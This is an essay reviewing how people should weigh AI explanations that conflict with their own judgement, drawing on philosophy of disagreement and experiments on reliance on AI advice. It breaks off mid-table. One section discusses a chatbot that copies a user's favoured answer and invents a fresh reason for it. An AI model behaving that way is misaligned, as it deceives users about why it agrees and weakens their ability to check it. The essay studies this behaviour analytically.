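How much a user's surprise at the evidence suggests an error also depends on what the user knows. Much of the evidence that leads a specialist to a correct diagnosis would surprise a patient, so the patient's surprise is a poor sign of error. Sound reasons seldom surprise a radiologist who has read thousands of X-rays, so her surprise is a better sign. It is a weaker sign when the AI has analyzed measurements that radiologists have never studied, because her experience doesn't cover them.

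### An irrelevant cue and an unknown signal

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial system for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on photographs of 107 harmless moles. It wrongly flagged 17 of them, and 58 when the same moles had surgical ink on the skin beside them. Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles, so the system had probably learned from photographs in which ink appeared more often near melanomas.

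In 2011, Beck and colleagues at Stanford built a program that measured 6,642 features in images of breast cancer tissue and used them to predict how long patients would survive. Pathologists normally grade these tumours by examining the cancer cells. The program's predictions also relied on features of the stroma, the connective tissue around those cells, and these were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells. Beck and colleagues described the stroma's structure as a previously unrecognized sign of a patient's prospects.

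A specialist might have found both cues odd, but that reaction alone would not have told her which one to trust. Winkler and colleagues showed that the ink cue was unreliable by changing the ink while leaving the mole alone. Ink can't make a harmless mole cancerous, so a system that changes its answer when ink appears is making a mistake. Beck and colleagues developed their program with patients from the Netherlands and tested it on patients from Vancouver, where it still predicted survival after they accounted for the signs doctors already used.

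Testing on new patients might not have revealed that the system relied on ink. If dermatologists everywhere mark suspicious moles, such a system could do well at many new hospitals. It would fail where dermatologists didn't mark moles this way, much as the X-ray detectors in Zech and colleagues' experiment failed at a hospital system where their cue no longer worked. A strange cue is therefore more credible if it predicts well in new places and nobody can find an ordinary habit, such as marking moles, that would explain its success.

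### When should users doubt their own sense of evidence?

A user without test results has to decide whose judgement to trust. Philosophers study this as *peer disagreement*, in which two people who are equally good at judging a question reach different answers from the same evidence. On a *conciliatory* view, each should move towards the other's opinion, while on a *steadfast* view, a person can sometimes keep her own, for instance because she judged the evidence correctly.

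Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a conciliatory rule that also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself. Under this rule, the user should set aside her reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely she would be to be right in a disagreement like this one. For the doctor, that probability is 14 out of 38, or 0.37, which leaves a 0.63 probability that the system is right.

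Elga argues that favouring one's own answer beyond this leads to absurdity. Suppose the doctor considered the system her equal but was 70% confident in her own answer in every disagreement. After 100 disagreements, she would believe that she had been right in about 70 cases and the system in about 30. She would have concluded that she was the better judge without seeing any test results.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and know two theories that could explain his symptoms. One theory is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. Each doctor gives 65% to one theory and 35% to the other, but they favour different theories because they weigh simplicity and fit differently. One doctor's preferred theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that this doctor can't prescribe it while admitting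 that the evidence supports his colleague's opinion equally well. In his view, the doctor should either conclude that she has weighed the evidence badly or become less confident.

A user can't conclude that the system is wrong just because it disagrees with them. According to Christensen, a person should judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without using the reasoning under dispute. If the dispute is about whether a patch is a scar, the user can't cite "this is a scar" as a reason to think the system is wrong.

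Some answers are too absurd to take seriously. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45, so each should now consider the two figures about equally likely to be right. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could have dismissed it, because checking that a share doesn't exceed the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic.

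Being confident is not enough to dismiss a disagreement. Christensen also imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which players add three numbers and compare the total with the winning one. Someone adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket and is almost certain that it lost. The friend then adds them up and finds that it won. Either of them could have made a mistake, so the first person should become much less sure, even though the odds against any ticket were a million to one.

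The same distinction applies to strange evidence. If the system points to a scanner mark in the corner of the image, the doctor can reject the mark as evidence of infection because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. That fact is far more certain than her reading of any single X-ray and doesn't depend on that reading. If the system points to faint lines inside the lung, she has no such independent reason to reject them. Her belief that the lines mean nothing is part of the dispute, so she should doubt it to the extent that the system's record is better than hers.

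### Is it enough to compare records?

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving both opinions equal weight ignores the evidence behind them. If the evidence makes a hypothesis unlikely, one person may correctly give it a probability of 0.2 while her equally competent colleague misjudges the evidence and gives it 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, even though one of them read the evidence correctly. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they average their opinions, they will consider 0.8 the reasonable conclusion. Kelly thinks people should consider everything they have, including the original evidence and the opinions.

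Suppose the patch on the X-ray really is an old scar. The doctor recognises it, but the system outlines the patch and answers "pneumonia". Under Elga's rule, she gives the system's answer a probability of 0.63, which is too low to start treatment at once, so she asks a radiologist. On a strongly steadfast view, she can keep her diagnosis because she read the image correctly. But a doctor who mistakes a real infection for a scar feels just as sure that she has read the image correctly. If the doctor kept her own answer in all 38 disagreements, she would be right only 14 times.

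So the steadfast view is a poor guide to what she should do, although it may correctly describe who judged the evidence well. But Kelly's objection shows that she shouldn't stop at comparing records. She could look for last year's X-ray. If it shows the same patch, that is strong evidence of a scar that the 0.63 doesn't include. But if she had already used that X-ray in her diagnosis, looking at it again adds little, because her 70% record already reflects how well she makes that kind of comparison.

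Kelly also agrees with the other side that when people have only the opinions of equally reliable judges to go on, they should weigh those opinions equally, as they would with two equally accurate thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. A patient who can't read an X-ray at all is in roughly this position.

Philosophers have not settled the general question. *More hope for conciliationism* says the conciliatory view has received mostly negative attention since these early papers, but argues that the view probably follows if evidence that one may have made a mistake should affect one's beliefs at all.

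The doctor might also distrust the system because it has cited odd evidence before. Elga allows similar reasoning in ethics. In his example, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about many questions closely linked to abortion, so she doesn't count Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion itself. This reasoning is riskier in medicine, where the doctor may also be wrong about the odd evidence. Laboratory results can often show whether the system was right in those earlier cases, and she should use them instead of her impression.

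### Users who can't judge the evidence at all

Many users know too little to judge whether a piece of evidence is relevant. Goldman asks how such a person could choose between two experts and lists five things to consider: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, how others rate their expertise, any interests that might bias them, and their past records.

Arguments can help even when the listener can't check them. If one expert answers every objection and the other never replies, that is some sign that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only skill in debate. That warning applies strongly to chatbots, which can answer almost any objection fluently.

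Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A hospital has similar reason to be cautious when the only study supporting an unusual cue comes from the company that sells the system.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, although a novice seems unable to judge whether the expert's past answers were right. His solution is that some answers become easy to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether one happens. In the same way, a person who knows nothing about pathology can understand that patients with one kind of tissue lived longer.

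An overall record can still mislead when the evidence is unfamiliar. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and usually cites familiar evidence. The few cases with unfamiliar evidence hardly affect that figure, and the system may do much worse on them, as in the example where the probability was 0.40. The user needs a separate record for those cases. She should ask someone who can judge the system's reason if no such record exists, a wrong answer would do serious harm, and the reason makes no sense to her.

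### When the cited evidence may not be the real evidence

All of this has assumed that the explanation is faithful. If it may not be, agreement for a different reason is less reassuring. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time tells a chatbot which answer she favours. In half of all cases, the chatbot works out its own answer and is right 80% of the time. In the other half, it adopts hers and invents a new reason for it. Out of 100 questions, they would agree on 81, and the shared answer would be right on 63 of those. An answer they agree on therefore has a 0.78 probability of being right, compared with 0.90 if the chatbot always worked independently. The new reason makes the chatbot's answer look independent when it may have copied hers. She can avoid this by asking before she reveals her own view.

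Surprising evidence should also lower the user's confidence less when the explanation may be invented, because the answer may rest on better evidence. In the task with few valid routes, a surprise lowered the probability that the answer is right from 0.80 to 0.40. If half of the explanations are invented, and the invented ones surprise the user 10% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong, a surprise lowers the probability only to 0.60.

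How much it weakens depends on what invented reasons look like. Training tends to favour convincing explanations, so an invented reason will usually be conventional. A system inventing a reason to satisfy the doctor would be unlikely to choose a mark in the corner of the image. If invented reasons surprise the user only 2% of the time, most surprising explanations are faithful, and a surprise lowers the probability to 0.47.

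A user also learns less from refuting an explanation that may be unfaithful. Suppose the doctor disagrees with the system and then discovers that the faint lines it outlined are a fold in the patient's gown. If the outline was faithful, the system based its answer on the gown, and she can disregard that answer. If the outline was invented, the answer may rest on a real sign elsewhere in the image, and the discovery gives her no new reason to doubt it. Since she can't tell which is true, her estimate of the probability that the system is right should fall below 0.63, but not as far as if she knew it had relied on the fold.

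## How do people decide when the AI's reasons clash with their own?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI's reading of an X-ray could compare its track record with hers, look for last year's image, and check how often the AI has been right when its explanation included unfamiliar evidence. In experiments, few people are this methodical. Most go by how sure they already feel and whether anything in the explanation bothers them, and they check more when checking is easy.

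### How people overrule an AI

Two studies from 2023 examined how people reason about an AI's explanation, and more recent experiments extend them. In one, Chen and colleagues asked 26 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, to make 16 judgements alone and then the same 16 in a different order with an AI's help. Half of the participants guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The rest read online biographies and guessed each person's profession. Participants thought aloud while they used the AI. It was right on only 10 of the 16 cases because the researchers had deliberately included extra mistakes.

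Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. For eight cases, bars or coloured words showed how much each feature had supposedly influenced the AI's answer. For the other eight, the screen showed the two most similar people in the AI's training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

Participants overruled the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the answer. One, who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot, said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Others thought the AI used a feature wrongly, for example by giving too little weight to age. Others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case, such as wrong answers about two similar people.

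People without a strong opinion studied the explanation more closely. They usually accepted the AI's answer if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or couldn't make sense of it. One of them looked at the feature weights for a long time, said "Doesn't seem unbelievable to me," and went with the AI's answer.

Adding up the results for both tasks gives 208 decisions with each kind of explanation:

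| First answer, alone | AI's answer | Right in the end, with feature weights | Right in the end, with similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

People shown feature weights were right 62.5% of the time, the same as the AI alone and barely better than the 61% for people working alone. People shown similar cases were right 71% of the time. The weights often led people to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. Chen and colleagues think the weights disrupted people's judgement, particularly in the biographies, where the colours covered the text. One participant said the display led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading.

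The similar cases were a clearer sign that the AI might be wrong. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both similar people. It was also wrong about the current person every time, and participants got 20 of the 23 right. Participants sometimes also learned about the task from the examples. One had guessed that a biography described a psychologist, but changed the answer to "teacher" after recognising an organisation that also appeared in a similar biography.

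The similar cases are shown with their true answers, which gives people information about the AI's accuracy that feature weights don't. The advantage of this display may therefore have little to do with explaining the AI's reasoning. The sample was also small, and Chen and colleagues ask readers to focus on the broad pattern. People were poor judges of which display helped them. Of the 11 who preferred feature weights, 7 did better with similar cases.

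### When checking is worth the effort

People who accept a wrong answer may have decided that looking for a mistake wasn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone, and if being right matters enough to justify the effort of checking.

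Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people and a simulated AI that chose one of four possible exits from a maze. The AI was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the mistake.

| What the researchers varied | Comparison | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
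| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty of the maze | A highlighted path or no explanation | No clear difference in small (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) mazes; less acceptance with the path in large ones (50 × 50) |
| Clarity of the explanation | A highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | Less acceptance with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| Visibility of the mistake | A path that turned blue after crossing a wall, or less obvious explanations | No acceptance at all among the 15 people who saw the blue path |
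| Reward | 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze | Less acceptance with the larger bonus |

In the remaining experiment, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues' main failed prediction was that the highlighted path would help with the medium maze. They suggest that the maze wasn't hard enough for the path to save much effort.

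The size of the bonus affects whether checking the AI's answer is worth the effort. Suppose the AI is right on four mazes in five, and checking always leads the user to the right exit. Checking then earns an extra bonus on one maze in five, so a 50-cent bonus makes it worth 10 cents per maze. Participants usually received $4 for 20 minutes, and at that rate 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of work. With a 1-cent bonus, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, or less than a second of work. Skipping the check is then sensible, even though the experiment counts each wrong answer the participant accepts as over-reliance.

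The blue path works more like an error alarm than an explanation, because a real system that could detect where its path crossed a wall would presumably have searched for another exit.

The effort of checking also can't be the only cause of over-reliance. Chen and colleagues' participants were paying attention, since they had to describe what they were thinking, but they still accepted many wrong answers when shown feature weights. Unlike a path through a maze, feature weights don't give readers a way to check the answer, however carefully they study them.

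### When people turn to the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task and made checking easy. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used without leaving the screen. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

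One group also read an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, the explanation was that the claim came from a misquotation, and that according to the original, a well-placed windmill could within three years generate as much energy as it took to build. Another group read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

The AI was right about half of the claims. Participants used 73.4% of its correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, so they could tell them apart fairly well. The type of explanation had no measurable effect on how well they did this.

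Participants, who could name more than one source, said they had based their decisions on the documents in 68% of cases, the AI's explanation in 52% and their own knowledge in 20%. The figure for explanations was about 60% in the two groups that received a real explanation. The researchers had replaced claims that early testers knew too much about, so people would probably rely more on their own knowledge when the subject is familiar.

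People relied less on the documents when they could read an explanation, which was shorter. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Participants' comments suggest that they turned to the documents when an explanation seemed thin or flawed, and some said that comparing the two helped them catch the AI's errors. Participants named the explanation as a basis for their decision more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

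People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less, although both correlations were weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Checking is a reasonable response to distrust, but when people who trust the AI check less, they have less independent information about whether their trust is justified.

In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on the links an AI provided. In their own experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The difference fits the cost-benefit account, because opening a document on the same screen takes less effort than visiting another website. But every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved decisions.

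The researchers had also removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider the documents reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge reliability themselves, as readers outside the laboratory have to, and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. This is a poor test because unreliable documents can also include numbers.

### Bad reasons for right answers

Someone who finds a flaw in an explanation may reject an answer that was right. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues studied this in *Explanations considered harmful*, where 22 master's students in artificial intelligence worked on 19 logic puzzles and saw what looked like ChatGPT's answers. Thirteen answers were right, but six of those came with an irrelevant explanation. In one puzzle, the odd word out was "flowers", because the other words were all names of flowers. The AI correctly chose "flowers"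 but explained that the other words were colours.

Students scored much lower on these six puzzles than on the seven where a right answer came with a good explanation. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than one from these six about 79% of the time. The effect was larger for students who did badly overall. The AI's answers still helped on average, but students kept their first answers more often when the explanation was irrelevant. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI stands for explainable AI) because a poor explanation makes the answer look worse than it is.

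The study used only a few puzzles and students, and the two sets contained different puzzles, though the ones with irrelevant explanations were if anything easier. No set had right answers without explanations, so the results can't show whether the irrelevant explanations lowered scores or the good ones raised them. Experiments that vary explanation quality more systematically can separate these possibilities.

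The students may not have noticed the flaws. Their confidence didn't differ significantly between the two sets, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students didn't detect the bad explanations. If they're right, the name "halo effect" is harder to justify, because an unnoticed flaw can't make an answer look worse. But with 22 students, the test could easily have missed a real difference in confidence.

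A student who became suspicious because of a misleading explanation would have been reasoning well. Of the 12 answers with misleading explanations, 6 were right and 6 were wrong, while all 7 answers with good explanations were right. A misleading explanation should therefore have lowered the probability that the answer was right from 68% (13 of 19) to 50%. The students had been told that the AI was right about 70% of the time, but they couldn't have known the lower figure, especially as the AI's first nine answers were right. If they made a mistake, it was rejecting the answer instead of checking it. Anyone who sees that the other words are flowers can tell that "flowers" is the odd one out, regardless of what the AI wrote about colours.

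### Judging first and reading the AI's reasons later

Researchers need to know what someone thought beforehand to tell whether an explanation changed their mind. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and guessed whether it had finished first or last. They then saw a supposed AI's predictions and could change their answers.

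Half of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw what Spillner and colleagues call "bogus explanations", which sounded plausible but had nothing to do with how the predictions were made. The researchers picked a random line from each song and had ChatGPT explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average, whether or not they saw explanations. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with them. Among the 31 people who completed a questionnaire about trust, those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median score of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. None of these differences was statistically significant.

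The results don't show that bogus explanations are harmless, because so few people switched that an effect would have been hard to detect. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people became attached to the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, and people who see the AI's answer first may be easier to sway. The participants also weren't good at spotting false explanations. The researchers had told them that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, yet some explanations praised the singer's delivery. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed this out, and most called the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

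### Choosing advisers on questions of value

Park and colleagues studied which AI advisers people prefer. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and used the answers to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisers then commented on each dilemma. One recommended the favoured option for reasons that matched the person's values, another recommended it for different reasons, and the third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. For someone who puts friendship first, the third adviser might recommend missing a friend's party, arguing that exhausting oneself is bad for the friendship.

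When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option 40% of the time. They picked the adviser that matched them on both values and decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only on the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it starts from something they care about.

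The numbers may also have a less surprising explanation. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured option and together received 60% of the votes, so they may have split the people who wanted that advice. Participants also never said what they would do themselves. Some may have preferred the option scored as contrary to their values on the questionnaire, in which case the "opposing" adviser agreed with them.

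Participants then imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. The earlier favourite lost its lead, and no other adviser clearly took it. People could now refuse all three, and they did so 12% of the time when choosing one to give advice, 27% when choosing one to draft a message and 38% when choosing one to act for them. The advice and action choices covered the same six tasks, so different tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. But nothing was at stake, and participants didn't see how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

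We can infer little from these preferences about how people choose advisers on factual questions. If a question has no right answer, nobody can count how often a preferred adviser leads people to one. It also makes sense for people to choose an adviser who shares their values when deciding what to do with their own lives, but in a diagnosis, an adviser who shares the doctor's reasons may also share her mistakes. The study can't show whether she would choose that adviser anyway, or follow its advice if she did.

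### Where these habits go wrong

Many people are less careful when the AI agrees with them. Chen and colleagues' participants decided more quickly when the AI's answer matched a strong opinion of their own, and sometimes didn't look at the explanation. This can be risky, because an answer that both the person and the AI give can still be wrong. In the income task, before seeing the AI's answers, participants had given the same answer as the AI in 141 of 208 cases. That answer was right in 95 of them (67%) and wrong in the other third. The AI alone was right 62.5% of the time, so agreement added little. If the participants' and the AI's errors had been independent, a shared answer would have been right about 72% of the time, but only 13 people did this task, so the gap between 67% and 72% could be chance.

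Another habit is to accept an answer if nothing in the explanation looks wrong. This works only if mistakes are usually visible there. On the income task, people who saw feature weights accepted 86% of the AI's right answers and 82% of its wrong ones, so their acceptance was a very weak sign that an answer was right. When they saw similar cases, they accepted 91% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. Professionals may know their subject well enough to find mistakes that these volunteers missed.

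People can also attach too much importance to small disagreements about reasons. In six of the decisions with feature weights, the participant and the AI both started with the right answer, but the participant switched to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants objecting to details in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. When a person and an AI reach the same answer but weigh the evidence somewhat differently, their agreement is usually a reason to keep the answer.

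When people disagree with an AI, feeling confident is a poor substitute for knowing how often each side has been right. In the Eurovision experiment, staying with one's own answer worked better because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 50%. Someone who judged seven of the ten songs correctly would have disagreed with the AI about four and been right about three of those. On the income task, participants and the AI disagreed 67 times, and the AI was right in 35 of those cases, so someone who always kept her own answer would have done about as well as someone who always deferred. Participants in both experiments had to choose without knowing these figures, and they could not have worked out which situation they were in from how sure they felt.

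## Do better explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Developers can improve an explanation by making it longer, clearer, more accurate or more faithful, by removing contradictions, or by adding sources. Any of these changes might make people accept more answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A likelihood ratio can measure how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of right answers the user accepts divided by the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts 60 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones has a ratio of 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2.

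The ratio can mislead on its own, because it can also rise when a person becomes stricter. Someone who accepts only 10 of 100 right answers and 5 of 100 wrong ones has a ratio of 2, but she rejects 90 right answers. The ratio for her rejections is 90 ÷ 95, or 0.95, so a rejection from her is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong.

### Five ways to present the same answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.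 Half of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose the other four at random.

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. The second also saw its reasoning traces, and the third saw short summaries of the traces. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation by another model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

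| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of accepting | Likelihood ratio of rejecting | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 0.86 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 0.62 | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 0.69 | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 0.54 | 60.4% |
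| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 0.61 | 60.4% |

Because half of the answers were wrong, these ratios are also the odds that an accepted answer was right. Answers that people accepted without an explanation were right 53% of the time, compared with 59% after a two-sided explanation. Even with two-sided explanations, the best kind, people were only weakly able to tell which answers to trust. If the same ratios held for a system that is right 80% of the time, accepted answers would be right 82% of the time without an explanation and 85% with a two-sided one.

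### Were the reasoning traces only persuasive?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support these conclusions less strongly than their wording suggests.

People who read traces and people who read two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. Trace readers accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the gap was 20.8 points for readers of two-sided explanations. Trace readers were about seven percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so the groups differed in how readily they accepted answers but hardly at all in how well they told right from wrong.

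People who read the traces also did better than those who saw no explanation. They accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and nearly the same share of the wrong ones, whereas persuasion alone would probably have raised both. According to the paper, only with the two-sided explanation did people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than without an explanation. But people who read the summaries also did both, by smaller margins.

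Palod and colleagues' use of the term "false trust" is also confusing. They define it as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. But by their own figures, it was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%), followed by those who saw one-sided explanations (43.9%), summaries (43.6%), traces (41.9%) and two-sided explanations (40.9%). In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the answer alone and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

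People accepted slightly more of the wrong answers when they saw one-sided explanations, 58.0% compared with 54.2%. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, still fell because acceptance of right answers rose by much more. A person deciding whether to act on an accepted answer needs to know the rate of false trust, while someone worried about how many of a system's mistakes will get past its users needs to know the share of wrong answers that people accept.

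The significance tests compare each of the other groups with the two-sided group. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly than people who saw both sides (p = 0.032, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). People who read one-sided explanations had 1.73 times the two-sided group's odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). Neither result meets the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that a common correction for four comparisons would require. In a simpler comparison, the two-sided group's accuracy advantage over the answer-only group could be anywhere from −2.6 to 17 points.

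Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.933) or in the share of wrong answers people accepted (54.0% against 46.9%, p = 0.139). No test compared traces or one-sided explanations with having no explanation. Two-sided explanations probably help somewhat compared with a bare answer, but nobody has shown that they are better than traces.

### Why arguments on both sides might help

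A two-sided explanation should help if it is harder to argue against a right answer than against a wrong one. Palod and colleagues' example shows how easy it can be to argue against a right answer. R1 had correctly solved an integral. The case for the answer went through the calculation, while the case against it listed slips that someone might have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step. A model could write such a list about any calculation. A reader who can follow the working can see that the slip didn't happen, but others see only a technical objection.

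Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations, 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with no explanation. When they had no idea how to solve it, they did slightly better with traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%), and judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation.

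When participants said they already knew the solution, the pattern reversed. They were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. Perhaps the objections made some of them doubt what they knew. There were few of these cases, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the explanation helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" explanations were right, compared with about 44% of the others. An explanation that seemed unhelpful was therefore only weak evidence that the answer was wrong, but people treated it as strong evidence. They rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already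 decided to accept.

### Does more reasoning make a difference?

People who read ordinary chatbot explanations often come away too confident in the answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right with the models' own internal confidence. On a standard measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and the actual rate of right answers, the gap was much smaller for the models than for people who had read the models' standard explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people's errors were mostly overestimates of the models' accuracy, although the models were somewhat overconfident too.

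People can be poorly calibrated and still tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every right answer a 95% chance of being correct and every wrong answer an 85% chance is badly overconfident about the wrong ones, but she has separated the two perfectly. With a stricter cut-off, such as 90%, she would accept only the right answers. A person who gives every answer a 90% chance needs better information, because no cut-off would separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

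In an experiment with displayed reasoning, longer explanations added less to this confidence than might be expected, given that psychologists have found people prefer more detailed explanations and many developers train chatbots on people's preferences. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each of 40 invented candidates, participants decided on their own, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, whether first or second.

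For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. Personality fit counted more than either of the other scores in the formula that determined which candidates should be hired.

A third of the participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another third saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation. The rest saw three lines of reasoning, all leading to the same recommendation.

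| Reasoning on screen | Agreement when both had the same information | Agreement when the person knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One line | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three lines | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Showing the reasoning raised agreement with the AI by about 4 points when participants knew something important that the AI didn't. The reasoning couldn't include personality fit, so it contained no reason to discount the score. One line of reasoning had about the same effect as three, so shortening it would not have protected people from this effect, at least in this task.

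Chen, Gao and Liang say that the reasoning "crowds out" what people know. The smaller gains in the last column fit that description, but each gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment. When people and the AI had the same information, those who saw reasoning were slightly more accurate, because the AI was better than they were and they followed it more. Their higher starting point accounts for some of the smaller gain, so a gain of 15.0 points instead of 18.2 doesn't mean that they ended up 3.2 points less accurate. The task was also artificial, and a manager who had met the candidates might hold on to her own impression more firmly.

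Palod and colleagues' results on length are slightly different. People who read full traces accepted more right answers than people who read summaries (75% against 66%) and only a few more wrong ones (54% against 51%). A summary may leave out the step where a reader could spot a mistake or confirm that there wasn't one. But each group was small, and the summaries came from a different model, so they differed from the traces in more than length.

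### Links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), sources had a clearer effect than explanations on how well people told right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A typical question was whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The chatbot's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

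The researchers chose questions that most people in an earlier trial had got wrong. As a result, Theta's wrong answers tended to seem more believable than its right ones, and people who saw only the answer accepted more of the wrong ones:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of accepting | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
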